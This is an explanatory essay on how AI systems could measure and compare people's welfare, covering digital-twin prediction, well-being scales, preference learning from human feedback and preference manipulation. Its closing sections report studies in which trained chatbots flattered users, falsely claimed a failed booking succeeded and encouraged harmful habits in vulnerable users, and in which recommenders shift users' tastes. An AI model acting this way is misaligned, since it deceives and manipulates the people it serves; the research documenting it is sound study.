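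Fitting a model to the specific question also helps. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to the same records the twins were given, plus other participants' answers to the question being predicted. It accounted for 15.4% of the variation in deviations, nearly three times as much as the twins. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested how well language models predict people's choices about which patient should receive a transplant. Showing the models 20 of a person's choices barely improved their predictions, but a small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices was right 82% of the time.

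Training the language model itself is less reliable. In both datasets where Ahn and colleagues could compare a twin before and after training, the trained twin captured less of what was distinctive about each person. In the Park revision, training reduced the average error in the economic games, but the model did this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. A designer following the five steps should therefore start with a simple statistical model of the reconsidered answers, and adopt a language model only if it better predicts the answers of the 400 people held back.

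### Reflective answers are a different target

Nearly all of these tests count a prediction as correct if it matches an ordinary answer. Ellis and Huang did the same when they tested agents on people's later choices. Retesting does not fix this, since Nadia could say 30 minutes twice, two weeks apart, without thinking about it either time.

Suppose reflection would reverse 30% of people's first answers to a yes-or-no question, and the model predicts those first answers with 68% accuracy. If its errors are unrelated to who would change their mind, it matches the reflective answer when it is right about someone who would not change (0.68 × 0.70 = 0.476) or wrong about someone who would (0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096), which gives an accuracy of about 57%. Asking people and using their first answers would be right 70% of the time.

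The reflective dialogue that Blair and colleagues built predicted the judgements individuals made after reflecting, but all of them had been through the dialogue. A welfare-maximising AI system has to predict what people would judge on reflection when they haven't been through such a dialogue.

Deliberative polls offer a harder test, and at least two studies have checked whether language models reproduce what happens in them.

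Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, simulated participants in America in One Room, the weekend of deliberation described earlier, from 13 facts about each person. The models answered the survey questions with and without a balanced briefing. On five questions about the opposing party, scored from 0 to 10, average hostility changed as follows:

| Group | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
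| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

A prediction that nobody would change would have been more accurate than those of any of the five models. Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with encyclopaedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 in both models they tested this way, more than three times the change in people who had deliberated about politics. At least some of the change in the models therefore had nothing to do with the arguments.

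The comparison is not entirely fair, because the models had only the briefing, not the rest of the weekend. The models are also about a year old. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and included discussion. It simulated a South Korean panel's 2017 deliberation on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, the researchers created 498 agents based on the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents. The agents read summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six.

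Among panel members who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming construction at the start and 59.2% at the end. In the simulated groups, support started between 29% and 89% and finished between 31% and 49%, so all six models predicted the wrong majority. Using the panel's first answers as the prediction would have given an error of 2.2 points. The agents' final support was similar when they could not see each other's arguments, which suggests that leanings built into the models caused much of the change.

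Each twin was based on only five facts about a person, and the simulated debates were much shorter than the panel's three-day session. Many panel members could also have changed sides in opposite directions, leaving the overall share steady. Jang and colleagues could not check this because the organisers did not release each person's later answers.

Both studies tested whether a model can imitate reflection, but neither fitted a model to people's answers after deliberation and then tested it on other participants, which the five steps require. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) trained models to represent individuals while a group looks for a consensus, which is a different task from predicting what those individuals will think after the discussion.

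A better test could use the existing public records from America in One Room, which contain 526 people's answers before and after the weekend. A researcher could fit a model on 400 of these people and use it to predict the final answers of the other 126. The model should beat both the average final answer and each person's own first answer, because a model that can't beat the first answer has learned nothing useful about the effect of reflection.

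### Does an accurate guess respect the person?

Some critics object to patient preference predictors regardless of their accuracy. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the objection that treatment decisions should reflect the patient's own values, and that a model that relies on race, age or income threatens the patient's autonomy. For example, a man might be resuscitated because other married men of 70 usually want to be, even though he had his own reasons for refusing.

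Earp and colleagues designed their personalised version partly to answer this objection, since it would draw on what the patient has written and valued. Starke and Jox reply that respecting a patient means understanding and applying the patient's own reasoning, which takes experience of the person's life and relationships. Earp and colleagues answer that the kind of understanding this requires is unclear, and that people don't always reach their preferences by reasoning. Relatives also have to guess, and they don't do it well. Surveys suggest that most patients care more about an accurate prediction than about sparing their family stress.

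The evidence from digital twins weakens the reply. A personalised predictor answers the objection only if the personal data affect what it recommends. If it behaves like the twins that Peng and colleagues tested, it will make much the same prediction for a patient as for anyone of the same age, sex and income. A hospital could check whether the personal data matter by running the predictor again with the same demographic facts but another patient's writings, and seeing how often the recommendation changes.

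Even a good reply in the medical case does not apply to Nadia, because she can choose for herself. For an unconscious patient, the alternative to a prediction is somebody else's guess. If the system acts on a prediction without asking Nadia, it replaces a decision she could have made. The prediction is easier to defend as a default setting that she knows about and can change.

### When to ask

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested a rule with 88 crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. A digital twin answered survey questions for them only when its confidence was above 75%. The researchers chose that threshold by experiment, to keep the twin accurate while letting it answer enough questions to be useful.

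A welfare-maximising system should also consider what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the prediction matches the person's reflective answer, *r* the chance that their answer to a direct question does, *L* the loss from getting it wrong, and *c* the cost of asking. The system should ask when

(r − p)L > c.

In the earlier example, *p* is 0.57 and *r* is 0.70. Suppose the wrong limit would cost Nadia the equivalent of £5, and answering a question would cost her 20p in time and annoyance. Asking gains (0.70 − 0.57) × £5 = 65p, so it is worthwhile. Three reflection sessions might raise *r* to 0.90, but they would gain only £1.65, and if they took £10 of her time they would not be worthwhile. For a decision about resuscitation, *L* is so large that the sessions would be worthwhile for almost anyone willing to do them.

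The system has to estimate *p* from reconsidered answers. A model that can predict with 90% confidence what Nadia would say tonight may be much less reliable at predicting what she would say after keeping a diary. The designer should check *p* separately for people with unusual preferences, because a model that mostly predicts the average will be most overconfident about them.

A system can also combine predicting what people want with asking them. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion from the commentators Ballantyne and Style that a predictor could draft a patient's advance directive, the document that sets out what treatment the patient wants if they lose capacity. The patient would correct and approve the draft while still able to. Nadia's app could propose a limit in the same way, but people may accept whatever it proposes. In the crowd-worker study, participants saw the twin's answer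 only after giving their own. If the app does the same for a random sample of users, it can measure how often its predictions are right before showing them to everyone else.

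## Putting different people on one scale

When the system added up what the limit was worth to Nadia, Ana and Ben, it assumed that a pound matters equally to all three. If Ben is struggling to pay his rent, losing £2 may hurt him more than gaining £3 would please Nadia. Better predictions of what each person would want on reflection won't solve this, because one person's preferences don't show how their gains compare with anyone else's.

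Utilities from gambles have the same gap, because their unit is arbitrary. Suppose a council can fund either an evening clinic or a bus route:

| | Clinic | Bus |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 3 | 1 |
| Ben's utility | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 4 |
| Total if we multiply Ben's utilities by ten | 23 | 31 |

Ben would make the same choices with utilities of 20 and 30 as with 2 and 3, even between gambles. Yet the council would fund the clinic on the first scale and the bus on the second. Adding 10 to both of Ben's numbers would not affect this decision, because both totals would rise equally. It could affect the decision of a system that gives extra weight to the worst off, since it might change who is worst off.

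### Circumstances and preferences

In *Well-Being Measurement*, Adler and Decancq (2021) write a person's well-being as w(a, R), where *a* describes the person's circumstances, such as income and health, and R is their preferences over such circumstances. They assume that R stays the same throughout a person's life and that the analyst has already corrected it for misinformation and inconsistency, so R can stand for considered preferences.

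Some writers defend two principles about well-being. The Same History Principle holds that two people with the same circumstances and the same preferences are equally well off. The Deference Principle holds that someone with preferences R is better off in one set of circumstances than another exactly when R ranks the first higher. Anyone who accepts the Same History Principle accepts some comparisons between people. If Thom's life matches Stacey's in everything that affects well-being, it would be odd to say that a gain to him can't be compared with the same gain to her.

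But real people differ in both *a* and R, and the two principles don't cover those cases. Suppose Ana earns £30,000 a year, is ill, and would give up £10,000 of her income for full health. Ben earns £24,000 and is healthy. On a scale from 0 to 10, Ana rates her satisfaction with her life at 8 and Ben rates his at 6. The system has £1,000 to give to whichever of them is worse off.

**Life satisfaction.** If the system uses their ratings, Ben gets the money. This assumes that an 8 from Ana means a better life than a 6 from Ben. Adler and Decancq reject raw ratings because an optimist can report a higher number than a pessimist even when both would prefer the pessimist's circumstances. They cite a 2015 study in which the least satisfied people had better health, nicer houses and higher spending than the people with the lowest equivalent income.

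A person's **equivalent income** is the income that, with everything else at a reference level such as full health, they would find as good as their present situation. Ana's is £20,000 and Ben's is £24,000, so Ana gets the money. The measure reflects how much each of them cares about health, but someone has to choose the reference level. Suppose we choose Ana's illness instead. Ana's equivalent income is then £30,000. If Ben would find living with the illness on £28,000 as good as his present situation, he becomes the worse off of the two. Marc Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert argue for full health as the reference level on the grounds that we should be able to compare two healthy people by income without asking how they feel about illness.

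**Utilities from 0 to 1.** The usual gamble method already gives each person's worst outcome a 0 and their best a 1. Comparing these numbers between people treats everyone's best outcome as equally good and everyone's worst as equally bad, which is hard to believe when the outcomes are only the available options. With only the clinic and the bus to choose from, Ana and Ben each give one option a 1 and the other a 0, so the totals tie even if one of them has much more at stake. The result can also depend on an option nobody wants. If the council adds a plan that Ben finds as bad as the clinic but that would be a disaster for Ana, with a utility of −17 on her original scale, her utilities become 1 for the clinic and 0.9 for the bus, and the bus wins by 1.9 to 1.

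Matthew Adler suggests anchoring the scale to two sets of circumstances in which people would be equally well off whatever their preferences. For Ana and Ben, we could set 0 at full health on £10,000 and 1 at full health on £50,000. Suppose Ben finds his present life as good as a 54% chance of the higher anchor and otherwise the lower, while Ana finds hers as good as full health on £20,000. If Ana felt the same way about risk as Ben, her figure would be 43%. If she is more cautious, it might be 63%, and the system would class her as better off than Ben because of her caution.

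Fleurbaey thinks that attitudes to risk should not affect a comparison between two lives that contain no uncertainty. Adler replies that a theory of well-being must also cover which risks are worth taking for a person's own good, and that it can't do this consistently without taking account of the person's attitude to risk.

**Extended preferences.** John Harsanyi's solution was to ask an impartial judge to compare living as Ana, with her illness, income and tastes, with living as Ben, with his. He thought that judges would largely agree, because people react in much the same way once we allow for differences in taste and upbringing. If they don't agree, the result depends on who is judging. In the version that Adler and Decancq set out, the judge has to accept each person's own ranking of circumstances and gambles, and can choose only the scale:

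w(a, R) = s·u(a) + t,

where u is a utility function that represents R, and the judge picks *s* (which must be positive) and *t* for each set of preferences. Choosing *s* for Ben is the same decision as choosing whether to multiply his utilities by ten.

| Measure | Ana | Ben | Who gets the £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £24,000 | Ben |
| Life satisfaction | 8 | 6 | Ben |
| Equivalent income, with full health as the reference | £20,000 | £24,000 | Ana |
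| Anchored utility, equally cautious | 0.43 | 0.54 | Ana |
| Anchored utility, Ana more cautious | 0.63 | 0.54 | Ben |
| Extended preferences | Up to the judge | Up to the judge | Depends on the judge |

In practice, choosing between the two preference-based approaches may matter less than choosing between either of them and life satisfaction. Adler and Decancq cite a comparison covering about 20,000 Germans, in which the people worst off by equivalent income were more similar to those worst off by a gamble-based measure than either group was to those worst off by income or life satisfaction. In data on Russia, however, the two preference-based measures sometimes gave substantially different results on whether the country had made progress between 1995 and 2005.

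### Worse off, or gaining more?

A system that maximises total well-being gives the £1,000 to whoever gains more from it, even if the other person is worse off. Suppose Ana would always give up a third of her income for full health. The grant would then raise her equivalent income by £667 and Ben's by £1,000. A system that added up equivalent incomes would give the money to Ben, even though Ana is worse off by the same measure.

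The designer could assume that an extra pound matters less to people who have more, for example by adding up the logarithms of equivalent incomes. Ben would still gain more, with 0.041 against Ana's 0.033. If Ana would instead give up a fixed £10,000 however much she earned, she would gain more, with 0.049 against Ben's 0.041. In 1988, Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson found a related problem with money-based measures of this kind. A system that uses them can reject a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one unless it gives absolute priority to the worst off. Other economists reply that such a transfer may take something from a person who values it greatly and give it to someone who hardly wants it.

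Adler and Decancq accept that equivalent income does not settle these questions by itself. Choosing how to assign numbers to people's situations also determines how large their gains are, even when a designer simply adds up equivalent incomes in pounds.

### When one person's 8 is another's 6

Life satisfaction ratings are cheap to collect, so they are worth keeping if researchers can fix their flaws. *A Happy Probability* (2024) explains that ratings can be added up like weights or incomes only if one person's 7 out of 10 means the same as another's and the steps between numbers are equal.

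Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tested the first of these assumptions with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. For example, they asked 3,358 online workers to rate how dark some on-screen circles were, from 0 to 100. Each person's answers were close to a straight-line function of the average person's, apart from random error. Two numbers can therefore describe how someone uses the scale: a "shifter" for how high their ratings are in general, and a "stretcher" for how widely they spread them. Here are some invented answers from Ana and Ben:

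| Circle | Average respondent | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 20 | 35 | 10 |
| Medium | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| Dark | 80 | 95 | 60 |

On this scale, Ana rates her life at 80 and Ben rates his at 60. Ana's ratings are always 15 points above average, so her 80 corresponds to 65. The average respondent gives 80 to the circle that Ben rates at 60, so his 60 corresponds to 80. After the correction, Ana is less satisfied than Ben, so she gets the £1,000.

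Real corrections are much less precise. With only a few calibration questions, Benjamin and colleagues found that corrected ratings for individuals were noisy and biased, so they developed corrections for averages, variances and correlations instead. Those are enough to study a population, but a welfare-maximising system needs a w_i for Ana. Only about three-fifths of the variation in how people used the scale was shared across topics, so questions about circles can't correct for habits specific to rating one's life. Researchers could ask people to rate the lives of fictional characters, but respondents may sympathise with the characters to different degrees or fill in missing details from their own lives.

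When Benjamin and colleagues corrected for differences in scale use and random error, the variance in well-being between people fell by more than half. A system that used uncorrected ratings would greatly overestimate inequality, and might move resources between people who differ mainly in how they answer surveys. The index built from trade-off weights has the same weakness, because people rate their own sleep and family life on the same kind of slider.

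### Are the steps equal?

Bond and Lang's *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) raises a separate objection, which would apply even if everyone used the scale the same way. Suppose everyone in one town is "pretty happy", while in another town half the people are "very happy" and half are "not too happy". If we score the answers 0, 1 and 2, from least to most happy, the towns tie. If we score them 0, 1 and 3, the second town is happier on average, and if we score them 0, 2 and 3, the first is. The survey established only the order of the answers, and all three sets of scores preserve that order.

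Economists often compare groups by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve underneath the survey categories. Bond and Lang show that this method can't determine which of two groups is happier on average unless happiness varies by exactly the same amount within each. Otherwise, stretching the scale can reverse the result. They examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and rejected the conditions that would allow a ranking without such assumptions.

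How much this matters depends on how far people's use of the scale departs from equal steps. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) found only mild departures in experiments, then recalculated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers to see what departures of that size would do. The direction of an effect on well-being almost always stayed the same, but the relative sizes of the effects were unreliable. This is reassuring for a researcher studying whether unemployment makes people less satisfied, but much less so for a system that must decide whether preventing one person's unemployment is worth more than treating three people's back pain.

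Even if the steps on a rating scale feel equal to people, they may not matter equally. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, surveyed 300 people who matched the British population by age, sex and party support. Participants read descriptions of five people's lives, from someone who loves their job, family and sport to someone who is lonely, disabled and short of money. The median ratings for the five lives were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

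Participants then chose between a guaranteed life and a gamble on a better or worse one. In the personal version, they imagined making a medical decision about themselves. In the social version, they imagined being policymakers choosing between a policy that gave everybody the same life and one that left some people better off and others worse off, without knowing which group they would be in. The chance of the worse life started at 1 in 2 and fell until they accepted the gamble.

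When choosing for themselves, the typical participant refused an even chance of moving down one life instead of up one, but accepted a 1 in 5 chance. When choosing as policymakers between outcomes that did not include death, they refused 1 in 5 and accepted 1 in 10. Cooper and colleagues take midpoints between these odds, which imply that a step down matters about 2.2 times as much as a step up in the personal case and 6.1 times as much in the social case. Because the offered odds were far apart, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 4 in the personal case and from 4 to 9 in the social case.

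Excluding gambles that involved death, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk, 87% were averse to inequality, and 73% were more averse to inequality than to risk. Neither attitude was related to their politics.

Suppose a policy would raise three people's life satisfaction from 6 to 8 and lower one person's from 6 to 4. The net gain is 4 points, so a system that maximises total life satisfaction would adopt the policy. The three gains still outweigh the loss if it counts 2.2 times as much as each gain, but not if it counts 6.1 times as much.

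The designer therefore needs to know what each figure measures. The personal choices are evidence about how much each step is worth to the person who takes it, so they should inform w_i. The social choices also reflect views about fairness, which belong in the rule for combining people's well-being. A designer who put the social figure into w_i and then gave extra weight to the worst off would count fairness twice.

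Cooper and colleagues also calculated what level of life satisfaction, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual spread in Britain, where the average is 7.45. The equivalent level was 6.99 or 6.80 using personal choices, depending on how they combined participants' utilities, and 6.53 or 5.69 using social choices. Part of the gap between these levels and the average may come from people exaggerating tiny risks. Correcting for a typical amount of exaggeration reduced the gap from 0.46–1.76 points to 0.30–0.74 points.

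Before combining the participants' utilities, they rescaled them so that each person's had the same standard deviation across the British population, which they describe as giving everyone equal voting power. Like stretching utilities from 0 to 1, this is a decision about fairness, and it means that people who care more don't get more weight.

### When people can't say

The example so far assumes that Ana knows she would give up £10,000 for full health. But she may be sure only that she would give up £4,000 and would not give up £14,000. Her equivalent income is then between £16,000 and £26,000, and Ben's £24,000 falls inside that range.

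Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with lives in which they had perfect health and social relations but a different income. Respondents could answer "Don't know", and 26% did, usually early in the questioning. Uncertainty was associated with slower answers, which suggests that these respondents found the comparison hard and were not just clicking through.

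If the system needs a single number, it can use

w = (1 − α) × lowest equivalent income + α × highest equivalent income,

where α is between 0 and 1. Ana's well-being is £16,000 if α is 0, £21,000 if it is 0.5 and £26,000 if it is 1, so she counts as worse off than Ben unless α is above 0.8. Burone and Decancq prove that any measure meeting four conditions must have this form. One of the conditions already requires a fixed rate of exchange between the two ends of the range, so the proof is less surprising than it sounds. It does make clear that the designer has to choose α, and that none of the conditions supplies it.

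Fleurbaey and Schokkaert's "safety principle" favours the lower end of the range. They argue that we should avoid ranking someone as better off if what we know is compatible with their being worse off. In the Dutch data, this gave priority to people who were unsure. Two-thirds of the worst-off tenth had answered "Don't know", and they had higher incomes than those in the worst-off tenth when α was higher. Only 42% of that tenth were still in the worst-off tenth when Burone and Decancq used the upper end of the range.

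Using the lower end creates another problem for a maximiser. If Ana makes up her mind that she would give up exactly £10,000, her measured well-being rises from £16,000 to £20,000, although nothing else in her life has changed. A system could therefore raise its total by persuading people to be decisive or, with α at 1, by confusing them.

In some cases, the system doesn't need to choose α. If Ben's whole range is above Ana's, he is better off whatever α is. If the ranges overlap but his lower and upper ends are each above hers, he is still better off, as long as the system uses the same α for both people. In the remaining cases, the system can ask Ana more questions or report that who is better off depends on α.

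### Choosing between two AI answers

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually have much less information than any of these measures require, because they pool different people's choices between pairs of responses. Suppose an AI system can reply in plain text (A) or with an elaborate visual layout (B). Here are two groups of users, with utilities on a common scale and choices that follow the noisy-choice model with β = 1:

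| Group | Users | Utility of A minus utility of B | How often they pick A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Everyone | −0.16 | 46% |
| Second | 90% who can see the layout | −0.40 | 40% |
| Second | 10% who rely on a screen reader | +5.00 | 99% |

In the second group overall, A also wins 46% of the time. But choosing A for everyone would lower average utility by 0.16 in the first group and raise it by 0.14 in the second. More comparisons would only confirm the 46%. The win rate doesn't reflect this difference because nobody can pick A more than 100% of the time, so someone who cares enormously makes nearly the same choices as someone who cares quite a lot.

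*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews results showing that this problem is general. Pooled comparisons can identify total welfare only if the chance of picking an option rises linearly with its advantage in utility, a condition that the models developers use do not meet. In an ideal case with unlimited data, standard reward learning ranks responses by how often each beats a randomly drawn alternative. This favours responses that most people find acceptable over those that a minority badly needs.

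The survey uses "distortion" to describe how bad the result can be. This is the highest total welfare that any policy could achieve, divided by the total that the chosen policy achieves, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. A distortion of 5 means that people could end up with only a fifth of the welfare they could have had. The bounds assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose with reliability η, which plays the same role as β:

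| Method | Worst-case distortion when η is large |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, with no penalty for moving away from the original model | At least about η, and at most in proportion to η² |
| Best possible with one comparison from each person | About η/2 |

If the approximations held at η = 10, even the best method could leave people with a fifth of the possible welfare, and the standard method could leave them with a tenth or less. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible bound. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote.

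The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because mistakes reveal which differences in utility are small. With η = 10, someone picks the better response 99.3% of the time if the difference is 0.5 and 99.995% of the time if it is 1, so it would take hundreds of comparisons to tell the two differences apart.

These are worst cases, and results on the available data are better. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, studied a method that in effect picks a person at random to decide each question. They prove that it can lose almost all the possible welfare when a small group cares intensely about something and the majority mildly prefers the opposite. When they tested the method on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI responses, this pattern did not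 generally arise, and the method lost only a limited share of the welfare. But in the data on AI responses, from 2,387 people, even the policy with the highest total welfare left some participants worse off than if the system had chosen at random.

Asking for slightly more information can help. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each person can be enough to work out how many people have each type of preference, if the preferences have a simple enough structure. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. With enough answers from each screen-reader user, a developer could see that these users nearly always need plain text.

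The developer would still have to choose a unit for each person's utilities, because using the same β for everyone favours careful choosers. Wojtowicz and colleagues let the designer set a weight for each person and a minimum level of welfare for everyone. They point out that developers already set such weights when they decide whose feedback to collect, even if they never write the weights down.

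## Keeping the system from shaping what it measures

Every measure described so far takes people's preferences as given. But a system that chooses what Nadia sees every evening also influences what she will want next month. If its score depends on how well it satisfies her preferences, it can raise that score by giving her what she wants, or by getting her to want what is easy to supply.

Suppose Nadia prefers cooking clips, which are scarce, to prank videos, which are plentiful. After a month of pranks, however, she would acquire a lasting taste for them and lose interest in cooking. This is what a month of each would be worth to her, on a scale from 0 to 10:

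| | Cooking clips | Pranks |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia now | 6 | 4 |
| Nadia after a month of pranks | 2 | 9 |

Over two months, the system scores 6 + 6 = 12 if it shows her cooking clips and 4 + 9 = 13 if it shows her pranks, so it shows her pranks. By her original preferences, the cooking clips were better by 12 to 8. By her new ones, the pranks were better by 18 to 4. A system that planned only one month ahead would choose the cooking clips, but over a year the pranks score 103 and the cooking clips 72. Better measurement would not change the system's choice, because every number in the table is already correct.

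### Reward functions that change

Micah Carroll and his co-authors formalise the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In standard reinforcement learning, a single fixed reward function scores every step. Their model adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function. The total score is

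U = Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

where s_t is the state of the world at step *t* and a_t is the system's action. The designer has to decide which θ scores each step. In Nadia's case, the two rows of the table are two reward functions, and they disagree about what the system should do.

In the main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. He gives the first one −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he gives each later one +100. The total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead, and scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time, will therefore convert him.

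Carroll and his co-authors prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the original one after a change. A system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change if the person's average reward afterwards would be higher than the best average the system could achieve without it. For Nadia, the average is 9 with the change and 6 without it.

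A shorter planning horizon helps in these cases but makes others worse. Clickbait gets attention immediately but later reduces users' trust in the platform, so a system with a short horizon will use it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

### Which preferences should count?

Carroll and his co-authors compare eight rules for choosing which preferences count and find that each can fail. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. He won't pursue this ambition without encouragement, and he would hate being a poet if he became one.

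| Rule | Preferences that count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each step | It converts Bob if it plans three steps ahead |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | It converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Initial | Those the person starts with | If Bob starts as a believer, it keeps him one, and reconverts him if he changes his mind |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | It pushes Derek into poetry |
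| Constrained real-time | Those at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | A therapy chatbot could not help anyone to change their outlook |
| Myopic | Those the person has now, looking one step ahead | It shows clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer may choose badly, or may choose Derek's ambition |
| Unambiguous desirability | All those the person could come to have | It may allow the system to do nothing |

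Under the last rule, the system may act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no system. Suppose a month without the feed is worth 5 to Nadia, whichever tastes she has. The rule forbids pranks, because her present self values them at 4. It also forbids cooking clips, because the prank-lover she might become values them at 2. Tastes that Nadia would have only if the system created them can therefore stop it from doing what she wants now.

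Developers already use methods that some of these rules describe. Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time resemble the real-time rule, because they score each item by what the user does when they see it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the final rule, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

We cannot determine from the mathematics which rule is right. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons, which Bob hates at first and later loves, the numbers stay the same, but many people would welcome the influence.

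### Paul the artist and Paul the banker

Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, argues against letting the person's new preferences decide, even though they are the ones the person now has to live with. He gives the example of Paul, a struggling artist. On a scale where 0 is the worst life he can imagine and 1 is the best, Paul rates his present life at 0.8. He rates life as a successful banker with a banker's values at only 0.3, because he does not want to stop caring about art. If he became that banker, he would rate the banker's life at 1.

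If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have in it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. Helping him keep his love of art would then count for less than replacing it with a love of banking. Voorhoeve objects that people care about which values they have. Someone in love, for example, usually wants to go on loving their partner, and would not be consoled to hear that they could become easier to please.

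Judging by Paul's original preferences also goes wrong. Once he is a contented banker, an offer to turn him back into an artist would count as a benefit, although he would see it as a loss. Averaging his preferences over time has the same problem. If he spent 30 years as an artist and then 10 as a banker, the average could imply that evening classes in art appreciation would make him better off, even though he now sees no value in them.

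Voorhoeve assumes that nobody has coerced Paul or undermined his ability to think, so the difficulty would remain even if a system influenced people only by honest means. The 0.8 and the 1 also come from different scales, so comparing them needs a common unit, as comparing Ana with Ben did.

Not every change of taste causes this trouble. Voorhoeve describes someone who cares only about pleasure and whose favourite meal changes from fish to steak. We can still compare her dinners, because she judges both by the pleasure they give her. Similarly, a feed that moves Nadia from cooking clips to pottery clips need not worry a designer if she wants both for relaxation. The designer should look more closely if she starts to want something other than relaxation from her evenings.

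### Good ratings for bad advice

A system can also raise its score by changing what people report without changing what they want. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

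Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because the automated tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company had earlier admitted, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI has not isolated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. But its user trials also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so they could not independently check a model trained to get more of them.

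An earlier simulation by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did isolate the effect. They trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In simulated therapy sessions, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded this, even when they were only 2% of all users, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. A designer who looked only at average outcomes could easily miss this.

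The descriptions of vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which may have made them easier to identify than real people would be. Adding safety training during the process did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in real conversations. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from a week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements or take over personal decisions. They then compared ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations:

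| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, judgements or actions | Above average |
| The user appears to have adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user appears to have acted against their own values | Below average |

People in the last group often said they regretted what they had done. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then felt it did not sound like them. People therefore gave good ratings to conversations that put them at risk and poor ratings once they had noticed the harm, but those who still believed something false saw no reason to complain.

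Such cases were rare. In the main sample, about 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and about 270 (0.018%) showed signs that a user had acted against their values. These are probably underestimates, because Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. The ratings also come from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer.

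Other training signals can offset some of the bias in ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which responses people would prefer. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, and they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite bad advice. This changed the rate of bad advice little, so the model neither strongly favoured such advice nor corrected for it.

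### When the interviewer is an AI

If designers try to avoid these biases by having a language model interview people about what they want, the interview can itself shape the answers, as the wording of the question did in Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) therefore treats asking about a preference as an intervention in how it forms. A language model adds to the risk because it can tailor its arguments to the person.

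In another simulation by Williams and colleagues, users asked a chatbot whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Simulated users who tried it and enjoyed it gave better ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users tried the harmful activity. This shows that training can produce a biased interviewer, but not how much such an interviewer could influence real people.

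An interview that changes someone's mind may also be working as intended. Kanwal and Tran report from their earlier research that students' preferences about education changed when somebody corrected their mistaken beliefs about it. A designer therefore needs to separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the interviewer.

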